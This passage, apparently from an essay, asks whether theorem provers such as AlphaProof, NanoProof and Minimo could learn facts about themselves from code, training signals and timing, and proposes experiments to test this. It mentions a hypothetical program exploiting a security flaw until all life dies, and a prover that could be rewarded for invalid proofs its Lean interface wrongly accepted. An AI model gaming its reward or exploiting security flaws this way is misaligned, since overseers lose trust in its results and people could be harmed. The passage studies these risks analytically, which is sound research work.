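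Even the training text for AlphaProof and NanoProof includes code, which is information about computers. Lean's developers wrote its theorem-proving component in Lean, so a collection of Lean code may include parts of the software that the prover works with. NanoProof's network is based on nanochat, a public program for training small chatbots, and NanoProof's own code is now public too. A later prover trained on web text could therefore learn how NanoProof works. If that prover's developers had reused the code, it would be learning about itself, but the prover would still need evidence of that.

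The need for evidence also limits Bob's warning about what an AI could deduce from its own code. Code is full of hints about the people who wrote it, such as comments, variable names and signs of what they wanted the program to do, but a reader has to know something about programmers to use them. A system that knew only mathematics could work out what the code computes for at least some inputs. It would need some idea of where programs come from to infer that someone wrote the code, and why.

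### Clues from training and timing

Even Minimo receives information that isn't in the axioms, namely which of its attempts succeed. Whether a conjecture is challenging depends on what Minimo can currently prove, so its training encourages it to keep track of its own ability.

AlphaProof does something similar when it searches for a proof. Its network suggests next steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be. Because the network learns from AlphaProof's own attempts, this estimate is in effect a prediction of AlphaProof's performance, and the search uses it to decide where to look. This comes close to a self-model in the sense used here. But the estimate can equally be read as a fact about the theorem, and the network doesn't need to distinguish the two.

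NanoProof's network first learns from human proofs to estimate how far a proof is from its end. It then trains on proofs that NanoProof found and some of the human ones. The network's input doesn't show whether a person or NanoProof wrote the proof, so the network can gradually change from predicting what people do to predicting what NanoProof does without representing either people or NanoProof.

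The choice of problems is another source of information. Theorems are the same for everyone, but someone or something decides which ones a prover works on, and when. NanoProof's training software reduces the share of theorems that NanoProof has proved repeatedly or never proved, so the remaining problems are mostly at the edge of its ability. A system that remembered its earlier problems could notice that they got harder as it got better, and might then suspect that something was choosing them in response to its results. NanoProof's network has no such memory. It receives only the current goals, and earlier problems affect it only through changes to its parameters.

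Timing can carry information about the physical computer. Byrnes gives the example of a race condition, a fault that makes a program's result depend on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. Time limits are a more ordinary example. Each of AlphaProof's attempts ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout. If the limit is a number of seconds, some attempts that time out on a slow computer would succeed on a fast one. A prover that could see these outcomes, and knew enough to interpret them, could learn something about its hardware. Two copies on different computers would also get different evidence, which could help each work out which copy it was.

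Now suppose that someone gives a prover a file of source code that may or may not be its own. The prover could run the code on a few hundred problems and compare the results with a record of its own answers. A close match would be good evidence that the code computes what the prover computes. But the prover would need a record that it could already identify as its own. So the test can extend what a system knows about itself, but it can't be the system's first piece of self-knowledge. (Knowing its exact code would also have a price, because such a machine can't know that everything it knows is true.)

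### From knowing to acting

A system that had worked out what it is might still not act on that knowledge. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* argues that when a model learns to predict data by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, nothing in the method pushes it to consider how its outputs affect the world. The paper allows for an exception if a model that does consider these effects would be simpler, but treats this as doubtful.

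This argument doesn't apply directly to AlphaProof, which learns from the results of whole sequences of actions. Its reward is −1 for each step of a proof, which favours short proofs, so it learns to choose steps for their consequences. But the steps are instructions to Lean, and the consequences that affect its reward are further goals in Lean. Influencing people or obtaining a faster computer would help only if AlphaProof could do so through those instructions, and its training gives it no examples of doing so.

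However, a system can affect the world without any self-knowledge. In the discussion of the oracle, Byrnes argued that such a system can at most repeat actions that happen to work, whereas the really dangerous systems plan ahead through events in the real world. A commenter replied with the example of a program that only tries to fill its memory with zeros. It happens to find a security flaw that gives it access to more memory, and then network requests that return large numbers of zeros. It soon floods other computers with traffic, and in the end all life on Earth dies. The commenter admits that this would take a lot of luck.

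Smaller accidents are more likely. Kripner and Straka found invalid proofs that their interface to Lean accepted as valid. They fixed the problem and also check each of NanoProof's proofs separately. Without such checks, a prover could get rewards for invalid proofs and learn to produce more of them. It would then be exploiting a fact about its software, possibly without any representation of software.

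### How could one test a prover?

There seems to be no published test of whether a mathematical prover knows anything about itself. *MathAdv* (2026) tests what provers know about mathematics and how well they reason. Sahoo and colleagues propose a "Mirror Test" for AI, with questions about a model's identity, training and circumstances, but AlphaProof and NanoProof can't answer questions in words because they output only proof steps and estimates of difficulty.

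A method from *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, would be easier to adapt. The model answers a question in one conversation and judges in a separate one whether it can answer that question correctly. A prover could estimate its chance of proving a theorem within a fixed amount of search, then try to prove it in a separate run. AlphaProof's estimate of difficulty is already close to the estimate this test would use.

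Good estimates of its own success wouldn't be enough to show that a prover knows about itself, since some theorems are hard for everyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* criticizes existing studies of language models for mixing up accurate confidence, memorization and real self-modelling. To separate these in a prover, one could repeat Binder and colleagues' comparison by training a second prover of similar strength to predict the first one's results from the first one's past attempts, then comparing its predictions with the first one's own.

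One could also test for grounding by altering the running system, as Lindsey did. For example, one could switch off parts of the network that the prover needs for proofs by induction. If its estimates are grounded, those for such theorems should fall along with its success rate. But the damage might also disrupt the estimates directly, so the experiment needs a comparison with equally large damage that leaves the success rate unchanged.

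Testing Sahoo and colleagues' claim about reasoning would require at least two versions of a prover, one trained on the usual text and the other on the same text without any passages about computers or AI. The experimenters would measure self-knowledge in both versions before and after more training in proofs, much as Sahoo and colleagues recommend for any attempt to improve a model's reasoning. If better reasoning is enough for self-knowledge, both versions should improve. If self-knowledge also requires premises about oneself, the version trained on the full text should improve more.

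NanoProof would be a convenient starting point, because Kripner and Straka have released its data, training software and parameters. The practice stage took 45 hours on a computer with eight graphics processors, plus two more machines to run Lean. Filtering the text would never be perfect, since even school problems mention people and machines. A system like Minimo would therefore be a useful third case. It was given no text, so anything it knew about itself would have to come from its own attempts at proofs or from information leaked by the software around it.
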